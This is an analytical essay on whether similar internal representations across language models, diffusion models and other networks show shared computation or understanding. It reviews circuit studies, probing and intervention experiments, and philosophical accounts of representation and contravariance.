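A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, looked at how circuits change when an autoregressive model becomes a diffusion model. They compared Qwen2.5 with Dream and LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA on four tasks:

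- *Indirect object.* The model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary".
- *Greater-than.* A film came out in 1975 and became popular in a later year, which the model has to supply.
- *Countdown.* The model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) = 24.
- *Infilling.* The model supplies a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

In the first two tasks, the text before the answer is enough to determine it, but in the other two, the missing text also has to fit what comes after it. Kong and colleagues confirmed this division by measuring whether a diffusion model's predictions of a token became less uncertain when the model was also given the text that followed.

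To find the circuits, the researchers made pairs of inputs that differ in a detail that changes the answer, such as the names. They then estimated how much the output would change if a single connection carried its value from the altered input. They used gradients for these estimates, which approximates activation patching without a separate run for every connection. For each model, they kept the 1,000 connections with the highest scores, using only examples that both models being compared got right.

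They summarised a circuit's depth by its centre of gravity,

centre = Σ l·A_l / Σ A_l

where A_l is the total score of the components in layer l. A low centre means that the most influential computation happens early. The table converts their overlap scores into the approximate number of connections that appear on both lists.

| Task | Pair | Shared connections, of 1,000 | Centre before conversion | Centre after conversion |
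|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5, Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen2.5, Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5, Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen2.5, Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

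Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps the old circuit where it still suits the task and rewires it where the model has to coordinate the whole sequence. The centres fit this conclusion well, since they moved slightly later for the indirect object task, a few layers earlier for greater-than, and nine to twelve layers earlier for countdown and infilling.

The overlap in connections fits less well with the claim that the circuit was kept for the indirect object task and rewired for infilling. Qwen2.5 and Dream share more connections for infilling than for the indirect object task. The overlap also depends on how the researchers alter the input. When they changed the names in the indirect object task in a different way, the number of shared connections rose from about 324 to about 561.

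One of Kong and colleagues' robustness checks casts doubt on the infilling result too. Dream's centre for infilling was 3.8 when it filled the gap in three steps, but about 10.6 with either two or four. The centre stayed below Qwen2.5's throughout, as they point out, but with two or four steps it was only about three layers below. That is a smaller shift than for greater-than, so the large shift that separates the two kinds of task is missing. Countdown is the more convincing case of rewiring, because almost no connections survive and the shift is large in both pairs.

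When they removed the shared connections for the indirect object, accuracy fell to 28.1%, while removing as many random unshared connections left it at 92.4%. This is good evidence that the model still uses at least part of the inherited circuit, although a stricter test would compare against removing unshared connections that had scored equally high.

Zeroing the outputs of the top-ranked components in layers 2 to 8 of a diffusion model cut its accuracy on countdown from 91.2% to 35.2%. Removing random or later components left accuracy at 89.4%, so the model depends on its early layers. Testing whether this dependence is new would require removing the same components from the autoregressive model.

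Conversion changes the objective, the direction of attention and the training data together, and Kong and colleagues don't attribute the rewiring to any one of these. Still, the countdown result counts against treating shared ancestry as evidence of shared computation. Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and still changes its representations from layer to layer in much the same way, but the two models seem to solve this task in almost entirely different ways.

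### Training a diffusion model to keep the old representations

Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, make the opposite case, that conversion should preserve as much as possible. They start with two copies of an autoregressive Qwen3 model. One copy stays frozen and reads the complete text from left to right. The other becomes the diffusion model, which reads the same text with masks and can look in both directions. Its training loss includes a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy:

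loss = denoising loss + λ · (1 − cos(h_diffusion, h_frozen))

Here h_diffusion and h_frozen are the two models' representations of the same token at the same layer, and the penalty averages over tokens and layers. Peng and colleagues set λ to 10.

After 200,000 training steps, the penalty had raised the share of HumanEval problems for which at least one of ten generated programs was correct. The share rose from 24.9% to 31.0% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 31.1% to 40.5% in one with 1.7 billion. The penalty also made training up to four times faster. With the penalty, a random sample of 0.8 billion tokens gave better results than the full 50 billion over the same number of steps.

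Peng and colleagues conclude that linguistic representations "are universal regardless of generation order", but their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. The diffusion model starts with the autoregressive model's weights, so the penalty keeps it near representations it already has. The experiment shows that these representations are useful for filling in masked text, but not that a diffusion model trained from scratch would develop them.

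The frozen copy also receives the text without masks, so its representations contain information about the words that the diffusion model must predict. Part of the benefit may come from a richer training signal, as when a small model is trained on a larger one's outputs. One could test this by aligning the diffusion model with a different autoregressive model of equal quality.

Some of these results fit Kong and colleagues' finding that conversion can move computation into the early layers. When Peng and colleagues aligned only the lowest third of the layers, the smaller model reached 25.0%, about the same as with no penalty. It reached 31.1% when they aligned only the middle third and 31.7% when they aligned only the upper third. The early layers may need to be free to change, though a few runs on one benchmark can't establish that.

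All these tests involve programming, and even in programming the results are mixed. When each model had ten attempts at each HumanEval problem, a version with 4 billion parameters solved 61.6% of the problems, slightly more than Dream's 59.2%. With a single attempt, it solved 30.5%, compared with 56.7% for Dream.

Two further results suggest that the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, may keep much of their old function after conversion, while attention learns to collect information from both sides. Peng and colleagues could freeze these blocks and the token embeddings without losing accuracy. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes adding the weight changes from an autoregressive model's final stage of training directly to a diffusion model. This worked, and it depended much more on the changes to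 the MLP blocks than on the changes to attention. Larger changes from continued pretraining did not transfer well.

### Interventions in both kinds of model

To test convergence across objectives, one would train an autoregressive model and a diffusion model separately on the same data and then run the same interventions on both. No study seems to do all of this, but some come close.

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small transformers of both kinds on the same text, with the same architecture apart from the direction of attention. The models had one to three layers and no MLP blocks. They studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. For instance, if a text has mentioned "Harry Potter", a model that reads "Harry" again can copy "Potter".

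They tested this with 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, so the models could succeed only by copying. They scored the models by the increase in the log probability of the right token compared with a sequence that doesn't repeat. Neither kind of model could do the task with one layer, and both learned it fairly suddenly with two layers.

Earlier work on autoregressive models explains why two layers are necessary. In the first layer, an attention head records the preceding token at each position. In the second layer, another head uses the current token, "Harry", to search for a position where the recorded token is also "Harry". The token at that position is "Potter", which the head copies.

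A diffusion model can't search this way, because the token at the position it has to fill is hidden and every mask looks the same. Catruna and Radoi found that the first layer instead writes the neighbouring tokens into the masked position, with one head handling the token on the left and another the token on the right. Heads in the second layer then find a position with the same neighbours and copy its token. This works equally well whether the matching position comes earlier or later in the text.

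The researchers confirmed the circuit by replacing each head's output with its average. In the two-layer models, removing the most important left-neighbour head lowered the score from about 3.7 by 2.1 to 2.5, and removing the right-neighbour head lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1. When the two neighbours implied different answers, the model gave both nearly equal probability, and removing the head for one neighbour made the model favour the answer implied by the other.

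The diffusion and autoregressive models use the context in broadly the same way, by matching a recorded context and copying what they find there, though they build the search differently and the diffusion model uses a second source of evidence. With two layers and only the left neighbours visible, the diffusion models scored 2.23 and the autoregressive models 3.46. With both sides visible, the diffusion models scored 4.39. But Catruna and Radoi removed heads only from the diffusion models and took the autoregressive circuit from earlier studies, so they didn't test the two circuits side by side.

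The diffusion models also represent the share of the text that is masked, which an autoregressive model has no use for. After the first layer, a linear probe could read this share from a single position (R² of 0.82 to 0.91). Catruna and Radoi copied the corresponding direction from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one, and the model became less certain of its answer, as it does when more of the text is masked. On average, the swap produced about 40% of the full effect, while a random direction of the same size had little effect. This is clear evidence that a training objective can determine which information a model uses.

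*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same intervention to full-scale diffusion and autoregressive models, though their training was not matched. It uses causal tracing, which corrupts the input until the model can no longer recall a fact, then restores the internal activity one place at a time to see where the fact comes back. The diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and the autoregressive models all had an early site at the last token of the subject, mainly in the MLP blocks, and a late site at the position of the answer, mainly in attention. The effect at the early site was weaker in the diffusion models, which suggests that they spread factual recall over more places.

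Dream may have inherited this layout from Qwen2.5, so LLaDA is the important case. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also traces factual recall in LLaDA to early MLP blocks, which read a state assembled by first-layer attention. The pattern holds when the model sees the object of a fact and must supply the subject. A shared location is some evidence that the two kinds of model recall facts similarly, but different computations can happen in the same place.

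In *DLM-Scope* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared the models using sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. When they replaced Qwen2.5's representations with these approximations, it got worse at its own training task, as expected. In Dream's early layers, the same replacement sometimes improved performance on Dream's training task. LLaDA showed the same pattern as Dream.

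Wang and colleagues also steered the models by adding single directions from the dictionaries. They scored the results on a combination of how strongly the intended concept appeared and how fluent the text remained. At layer 27, steering worked much better in Dream than in Qwen2.5, with scores of up to 0.38 against −0.02. At layer 14, Qwen2.5 did slightly better, at 0.14 against 0.11. The comparison is uneven because the direction was added to Dream again at each of 30 denoising steps. Each model also had its own dictionary, so these experiments don't show whether a direction from one would work in the other.

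### Sixteen models and 800 problems

The best-known evidence that similar language models reason differently comes from Usama and Chang, who tested whether models with similar representations use the same information. They compared 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, then added two with 70 and 72 billion. All 16 predict the next token, so the study can't show whether models trained on different objectives converge.

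The 800 problems are split equally among four benchmarks covering grade-school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Usama and Chang called a problem hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it and easy if at least ten did. The models' representations were more similar on the hard problems, with an average CKA of 0.897 against 0.830 on the easy ones, and neighbour overlap of 0.645 against 0.584. Usama and Chang argue that this contradicts the Platonic representation hypothesis, which they take to predict that models converge most where they represent reality successfully.

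The pattern varies a lot between benchmarks. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for everyday situations. In mathematics it was lower by 0.122. The four differences average about 0.02, much less than the difference of 0.067 for all problems together. Part of the overall difference may therefore come from a different mix of benchmarks among the hard and easy problems. If a group contains several kinds of problem, two models can have a high CKA just because both separate the kinds.

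Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is the exception because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so successful models have to use similar strategies. They say they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. It isn't obviously right, since even networks trained only on modular addition can differ in the frequencies they use and in how much they multiply their inputs.

For the other benchmarks, their explanation is that models spread their attention more widely over hard problems, which makes the representations more alike. In six models, the spread of attention was moderately correlated with difficulty (absolute value about 0.43). But they measured spread by entropy, which can rise just because a text has more tokens. If the hard problems were longer, the correlation could arise without any change in how the models process them.

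Untrained models would be a useful control here. Usama and Chang found that untrained models resemble each other more than trained models do, but reported this only for all 800 problems together. If untrained models also resembled each other more on the hard problems, the difference would come from the wording of the problems, because difficulty can't affect an untrained model.

The division into hard and easy problems is doubtful. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters got 55.0% of the problems right, while the versions with 7 and 14 billion got 49.4% and 51.0%. The 3-billion version scored 62.9% before instruction tuning and 56.4% after it. These results may mean that the scoring missed correct answers in an unexpected format. If so, several models solved some of the "hard" problems but were marked wrong because of how they formatted their answers.

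The study's largest difference is the drop in CKA after the layer where a probe can first predict correctness. Usama and Chang treat this layer as the decision point, but it is not necessarily where the model settles on an answer. All the representations come from the last token of the prompt, so they leave out any reasoning the model writes afterward. A separate comparison by depth gives an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision point.

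### Shared information about correctness

Usama and Chang trained correctness probes on one model and tested them on another, where the probes were 66% accurate. They compare this with the 55% accuracy they got from shuffled labels, which is too weak a baseline because always guessing the more common outcome would be only about three percentage points less accurate than the probes.

Even this small gain may not come from information about correctness. If most models do better in science than in mathematics, a probe can beat the constant guess by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. Shuffling the labels within each benchmark would test for this, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did for positions in a chain of reasoning. Usama and Chang also don't explain how a probe trained on one model can work on another model whose representations have a different length.

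The first version of the removal test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. That gives at most 70 answers, so the 1.5% that changed amounts to about one answer.

The second version used 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, and tested each of eight models on the 60 to 100 of these that it had answered correctly. Between 3% and 7% of the answers changed, with an average of 5.5%. This figure is more reliable, but Usama and Chang still don't report two of the checks for a removal test: whether a new probe failed after the removal, and how many answers changed when they removed random directions instead.

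The researchers removed single attention heads, which changed up to 63% of one model's answers. They note that this shows how important a head is in general, but nothing specific about correctness.

The main problem is the choice of correctness as the information to test, and a better removal test wouldn't solve it. An answer is correct if it matches the answer key, and a model can produce the answer without representing whether it matches. A student can add 17 and 25 without any view on how likely the sum is to be right. The probe may have picked up signs of difficulty, such as an unusual topic or a long question. Removing those signs should leave most answers unchanged, even in two models that reason in the same way.

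It is also unclear what a successful intervention on correctness would look like, because changing a model's representation from "this answer will be right" to "this answer will be wrong" doesn't determine which wrong answer the model should give. A quantity that the answer depends on would make a much better test. Suppose the problem is to find how many apples are left from three boxes of 12 after somebody eats five. If two models both compute 36 before subtracting, we could replace the 36 in one model with the 48 that the other computed for a problem with four boxes. The answer should then change from 31 to 43.

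## Whether convergence supports a conclusion about understanding or capability

Suppose a language model and an image classifier have similar representations of dogs. To conclude that they share an understanding of dogs, we need something like this argument:

1. *The two models' representations are similar.* This fails if untrained networks or shuffled inputs would score as high.
2. *Models with similar representations hold the same information.* This can fail even when the score is close to 1, if the missing information accounts for little of the variance.
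3. *Each model uses the information it holds.* Network 1 in the toy example holds x₂ and ignores it.
4. *Both models use the information in the same way.* Two networks can reach the same answer by different steps, as the two XOR networks do.
5. *The information is about the same thing in both models, namely dogs.* It might instead be about whatever tends to appear with dogs, such as leads and lawns in photographs, or about which words tend to follow "dog".
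6. *A model that uses information about dogs in this way understands dogs.* Whether this is true depends on what understanding is.

Experiments can settle the first four premises, at least for a particular piece of information, but settling the last two also requires philosophical argument. Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis covers only the first two premises and a version of the fifth, which is that models converge on representations of the events behind the data.

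### What it takes to represent something

Machine-learning researchers call any pattern of internal activity a representation. *What are representations for?* (Cao, 2022) lists at least three other meanings: a person's conscious thoughts, anything whose role is to stand for something else, and a scheme for encoding contents in physical form. Similarity scores only compare patterns of activity. A claim about understanding needs at least a pattern that stands for something, and philosophers disagree about what that requires.

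The weakest requirement is that the pattern carries information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives Fred Dretske's 1981 definition: a state carries the information that p if p is certain given the state and suitable background conditions. Other philosophers require only that the state makes p more probable. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in this sense, although the tree has no use for it. Dretske therefore distinguished carrying information from representing, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out.

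In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe three levels at which researchers apply the word "representation". A state may count as a representation because it carries information, because the system could use that information for its goals, or because the system does use it. They place linear probes and representational similarity analysis at the middle level and stitching at the highest. This can overstate what stitching shows, since a map trained on the task loss can make a receiver give the right answers with information it doesn't normally use.

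Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory belongs to the highest level. It starts from a *task function*, an outcome that a system produces robustly and that evolution, learning or something similar has stabilised. For Shea, a component represents a property if its correlation with that property helps explain how the system performs the task function. Cao's criterion is similar. According to *Representation biases*, Cao counts a pattern as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected content from it and if intervening on it changes behaviour in the way they would predict from that content.

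### Harding's tests and Yetman's reply

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into three criteria that researchers can test in language models:

- *Information.* The pattern carries information about the property, which a probe can show by predicting the property on new inputs.
- *Use.* The model uses the information for its task. To test this, researchers reduce the information about the property, leave other information alone, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way.
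- *Misrepresentation.* The pattern can be wrong about the property. To test this, researchers take an input on which the model fails and push the representation towards the true value. If the representation was wrong, the output should improve.

An intervention is evidence that a model uses certain information only if the model's output changes in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it chooses each word half the time after researchers reduce the information about whether the subject is singular, it was probably using that information. If it switches to "was", the intervention has damaged something else.

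Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, pushing the representation towards "noun" should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. A similarity score can't reveal this error, and two models that share it will look more alike as a result. Convergence can therefore come from shared errors as well as from accurate representations.

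Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts much of this but drops the misrepresentation criterion. Yetman holds that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The behaviour doesn't have to be successful. Someone who holds a map of Toronto with the compass pointing the wrong way will reliably get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to a single task, whereas a map helps with any journey in the city.

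The accounts disagree about whether both toy networks represent x₂, which both hold but only Network 2 outputs.

| Account | Network 1 represents x₂ | Network 2 represents x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying information is enough | Yes | Yes |
| Usable information is enough | Yes, if we count tasks it doesn't yet do | Yes |
| Shea | No | Yes |
| Cao | No | Yes |
| Harding | No | Yes |
| Yetman | The conditions aren't met | Yes |

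Yetman's entry for Network 1 is weaker than a "no" because Yetman leaves open whether the four conditions are necessary.

The argument from convergence has a problem under either definition of representation. If carrying information is enough, two models that carry the same information share a representation, but we learn almost nothing about what they do. If representation also requires using the information, we could infer something about the models' behaviour from a shared representation, but convergence can't establish that they share one.

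Even networks that share a representation in the demanding sense may not both succeed at a task. Suppose Network 3 has the same hidden layer and the task of reporting x₂, but its readout outputs −x₂, so it is always wrong. Networks 2 and 3 both represent x₂ by Yetman's conditions, but only Network 2 can do the task. Harding's test for use would have trouble with Network 3, because removing x₂ can't make its answers any worse, even though x₂ determines all of them. Harding acknowledges that it is less clear what to expect from the test on inputs where the model already fails.

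### What makes a representation about dogs

Landau and Keren criticize the fifth premise. They argue that the Platonic hypothesis has no criterion for determining what a representation is about.

They start from a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1987 and called the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever a model sees a dog, but a horse in bad light produces it too. We would like to say that the model has mistaken the horse for a dog. But the pattern correlates even better with "a dog, or a horse in bad light", and if that is what the pattern represents, the model has made no mistake. We can't determine from correlation alone which description is right.

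Comparing two models doesn't help determine what their representations mean. If both respond to horses in bad light as they do to dogs, their representations match whether we describe them as meaning "dog" or "dog or horse in bad light."

One common view is that a state's function determines its content, meaning what it represents. On the theories of Ruth Millikan and others, a state represents what it evolved to indicate or to help the organism respond to. Neural networks didn't evolve, so they raise a similar problem to Donald Davidson's thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a living person. The copy has no evolutionary history, so on these theories its internal states would have no content. Shea replies that they would acquire content as the copy learned from feedback and its successful behaviour stabilised. If he is right, training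 can give a network's states content too.

However, this reply makes it harder to infer shared content from convergence across training objectives. If a state gets its content from the function it acquired in training, similar patterns in two models can have different contents because training rewarded the models for different things. A pattern that helps a language model predict the next word may be about text, while the matching pattern in an image classifier is about what is in the picture. Harding adds that language models usually go through several stages of training with different objectives, so it isn't obvious which task is relevant.

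Interventions narrow down what a representation could mean but may not leave just one possibility. Cells in a frog's optic tectum, a region of its brain, respond to moving dark spots and help the frog catch prey. Researchers have known this for decades, but as Baker and colleagues note, they still disagree about what the cells represent. It could be "prey", for example, or just "small dark moving thing".

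Structural theories of representation are more favourable to the argument. On these theories, a system represents something partly by mirroring its structure, and similarity scores compare structure. But the scores compare the structure of models with each other, not with the structure of the world, and the same structure can fit several sets of contents equally well.

Yetman describes an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that illustrates this. They gave a language model 60 examples that paired colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. They then rotated the colour space, which gave each code a new name but preserved the relations between colours. The model did just as well, at 36%, compared with 13% when they assigned the names at random. This is good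 evidence that the model had learned how colours relate to one another. But those relations are the same before and after the rotation, so they can't determine which point is red.

The dispute over calibrating similarity scores is separate from the disjunction problem, although Landau and Keren think it is an example of that problem because larger models have more chances to match by accident. Calibration can show that a match isn't accidental, but even a perfectly calibrated score wouldn't show whether the matching patterns are about dogs.

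Their objection is strongest against the claim that models are converging on reality itself. It is much less effective against the weaker claim that models converge on a shared statistical structure, which Landau and Keren accept as a possible reading of the hypothesis. Researchers can still show that two models use matching information in the same way, since an intervention can establish this without settling what the information is about.

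### Understanding as an ability

Some philosophers would reject the sixth premise because they think understanding is a kind of ability, a view often associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle. On this view, a student understands long division if they can divide unfamiliar numbers, explain the steps and notice mistakes. Yetman describes a similar position in the debate about language models, according to which success on cognitive tasks is enough for having cognitive capacities.

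If understanding is an ability, internal similarity doesn't matter. To find out whether two models share an understanding of dogs, we should ask them varied questions about dogs and compare the answers. We should judge each model by its answers, whether the CKA between the models is high or low.

The classic objection comes from Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that imitates his aunt Bertha's conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The machine gives the replies Bertha would give, but it seems to understand nothing.

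A good behavioural test can make it implausible that a model is simply looking up memorised answers. The researchers who trained a language model on Othello also trained a version on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. Tested on ordinary games, this version still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original. A table of memorised positions would have failed on many positions from the missing games. Yetman warns that tests like this don't prove that a model works by manipulating representations, but thinks they make look-up very implausible in such cases.

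On Block's view, whether a system understands depends on the kind of process inside it, so each system has to be examined separately. Even if he is right, convergence would not settle whether the systems understand. Two copies of the Bertha machine would be identical inside, and neither would understand anything. Two systems might also both understand arithmetic while working in quite different ways.

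Goldstein and Levinstein combine the two approaches to ask whether language models have beliefs and desires, which they think require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have placed on representation, including causal effects on output and a history of selection, which training provides. But they find the evidence on dispositions inconclusive. If they are right, we could settle every question about a model's representations and still not know whether it believes anything.

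### The case from hard tasks

The best argument for taking convergence seriously is that hard problems may have few solutions. Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins call this the contravariance principle, meaning that the harder the task, the smaller and less varied the set of networks that can do it. Many different networks can tell a circle from a square on a plain background, but far fewer can recognise a thousand kinds of object from any angle and in any light. Two networks that can both do the harder task probably do it in related ways.

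Part of the principle is true almost by definition. If we call task A harder than task B when every solution to A also solves B, then A can't have more solutions than B. But A's solutions don't have to resemble one another. Even if A had only two solutions, they could be completely different.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) try to close this gap with theorems. They distinguish two ways networks can match. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant turns one network's representation into the other's. In strong alignment, the units match one to one, apart from scale.

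Weak alignment between two networks at two neighbouring layers provably forces strong alignment between the units that the task needs. Many networks use units that pass on positive inputs and output 0 for negative ones. The output of such a unit bends where its input crosses zero, and the next layer inherits the bend if it uses the unit. A linear map can stretch or rotate a representation, but it can't add or remove a bend. So if linear maps match the two networks both before and after these units, the bends must be in the same places, which means the units must match.

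The theorem guarantees that the share of matching units is at least

m / d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that any network of the same design must use there to do the task. Here m serves as a measure of difficulty. If a task needs 90 units and the layer has 100, at least 90% of them match. If the layer has 1,000 units, the guarantee falls to 9%.

Another theorem shows that if two networks match weakly at their final layer, and every layer is minimal, then the match extends backwards through the network layer by layer. "Minimal" means roughly that no unit duplicates the work of others. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of all possible weights. For transformers, the correspondence between units holds inside the attention and MLP parts of each layer, but not in the running total that passes between layers.

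Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They say researchers still need to find out whether real networks are minimal and whether learning tends to produce the exceptional cases.

There is reason to doubt the first of these for large models. LLaDA tolerates skipped layers, which would be unlikely if every layer were minimal. Small size alone doesn't guarantee a match. Networks with two hidden units can solve XOR in different ways, because its four inputs place few constraints on them.

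The theorem about spreading backwards also assumes that the networks' final layers match. This is reasonable for two networks that have learned the same task, but not for a language model and an image classifier, because one outputs words and the other outputs labels. Both may have to solve a common subproblem, such as working out what kind of animal is involved, and the theorem might then apply from the layers where each has solved it. But someone would first have to find those layers and show that they match, which is much of what the theorem was meant to show.

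### Other explanations of convergence

Even without the theorems, a shared constraint would explain several observations about networks and brains. Networks that recognise objects better also tend to predict activity in the visual system better. Early layers match early visual areas best, and later layers match later ones. Yamins and Nayebi argue that if the systems shared only a few task-relevant variables, the similarity wouldn't be so large, and it wouldn't follow the order of the layers or increase with performance.

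These observations suggest that something constrains the systems in the same way, but the constraint may come from the data rather than the task. In both photographs and captions, dogs appear with leads more often than with saddles. A better model will probably capture more of these regularities, however it uses them, so we would expect similarity to increase with performance under this explanation too. The order of the layers is harder to explain by the data alone, though any layered network has to compute simple features before the complex ones it builds from them.

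Some of the similarity doesn't require learning. Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks with successful designs often predict brain activity well above chance, though usually less accurately than trained ones.

Models may also share mainly the easy features, which often account for most of the variance. *Representation biases* suggests this might explain why quite different network designs match the brain about equally well.

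These explanations are compatible. Hard tasks might force models to share some computations while common data and easy features account for most of the similarity score. The score doesn't separate these contributions, so the contravariance principle is a reason to look for shared computation, but not to assume we have found it.

### How much each kind of evidence should change our minds

We can make this more precise with Bayes' rule, which tells us how much a piece of evidence should change a probability:

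odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

The claim is that two models use a particular piece of information in the same computation, at a stated level of description. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose we start with even odds, so the probability is 50%. We then find that the models' representations are similar. Say this happens in 90% of pairs with the same use and 80% of pairs with different uses. The ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises the probability to

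0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

Suppose that we instead swap the information between the models, and the outputs change as predicted. Say this happens in 80% of pairs with the same use and 10% of the others. The ratio is 8, and the probability rises to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%

Similar representations are only slightly more likely when two models use the information in the same way than when they don't, so similarity is weak evidence of similar use. A successful swap of representations between the models is strong evidence, because it would be unlikely if they used the information differently. It isn't conclusive, since a swap can succeed through an unusual pathway, or because a variable has the same role in both models even though they compute it from different things.

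With these numbers, a lack of similarity would be more informative than similarity. Similarity is absent in 10% of pairs with the same use and 20% of the others, so its absence lowers the probability of the same use from 50% to 33%. A failed swap lowers that probability to about 18%.

The contravariance principle affects the 80% estimate of how often models that use information differently still have similar representations. If a task is so hard that such models rarely look alike, the figure might be only 30%, and finding similar representations would then raise the probability that two models use the information in the same way from 50% to 75%. If easy features and shared data make almost all models look alike, the figure could be close to 90%, and similarity would leave that probability at about 50%. Researchers could estimate the figure by building pairs of networks that do equally well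 at a hard task but have been shown to use different computations, then counting how many pairs have similar representations.

Adding more similarity scores doesn't help much, because CKA, RSA and similar measures often respond to the same high-variance features and so tend to be wrong in the same cases. Even if five scores were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.125, together they would raise the probability only from 50% to 64%.

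The result also depends on the initial estimate. If we start with only a 10% chance that the models use the information in the same way, similarity raises it to 11% and a successful swap raises it to 47%. The initial estimate should probably be lower for a language model and an image classifier than for two copies of a network trained from different random initial weights.

### What a model does and what it could learn cheaply

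We can learn more about capability from convergence if we separate what a model can do now (exercised capability) from what it could do after a little more training (available capability). Network 1 can't output x₂ now, but it could if two readout weights changed from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A network that encodes only x₁ would also need its earlier layers retrained.

Baker and colleagues say that fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further for a new task, requires only that the model hold the right information in a usable format, whether or not it previously used that information. Something similar may happen in brains. They describe a region that may have evolved to represent faces and objects, and that now helps literate people recognise words.

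A model can have information without using it, which undermines the argument about understanding but matters less for available capability. Suppose a small readout trained on model A can detect whether a photograph shows a healthy plant, and a linear map accurately predicts A's representations from model B's. Then a readout for B could probably do the same, even if B has never had to judge plant health. Convergence can therefore help predict which models would be easy to adapt.

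The prediction depends on whether the map preserves the information the task requires, which an overall similarity score may not show. A better test is to train a small readout for the task and count how many examples it needs. If the readout fails, the model could still acquire the capability through fine-tuning, which can also change the earlier layers.

Availability may also depend on use more than the fine-tuning case suggests. A brain–computer interface uses a trained decoder to turn neural activity into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. Baker and colleagues cite research on macaques suggesting that the activity patterns that work well for this are largely ones already well established in the brain. They presume this is because the brain already uses them.

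Convergence is a poor substitute for testing whether a model can actually perform a task. If two models have similar representations and one can diagnose plant diseases, the other may still give useless answers because its readout uses the information differently.

Available capability also falls short of understanding if understanding is an ability. Somebody who speaks Spanish could probably learn Portuguese quickly, since they already know much of the vocabulary and grammar. This sets them apart from somebody who speaks only Finnish, but it doesn't mean they can already follow a conversation in Portuguese.
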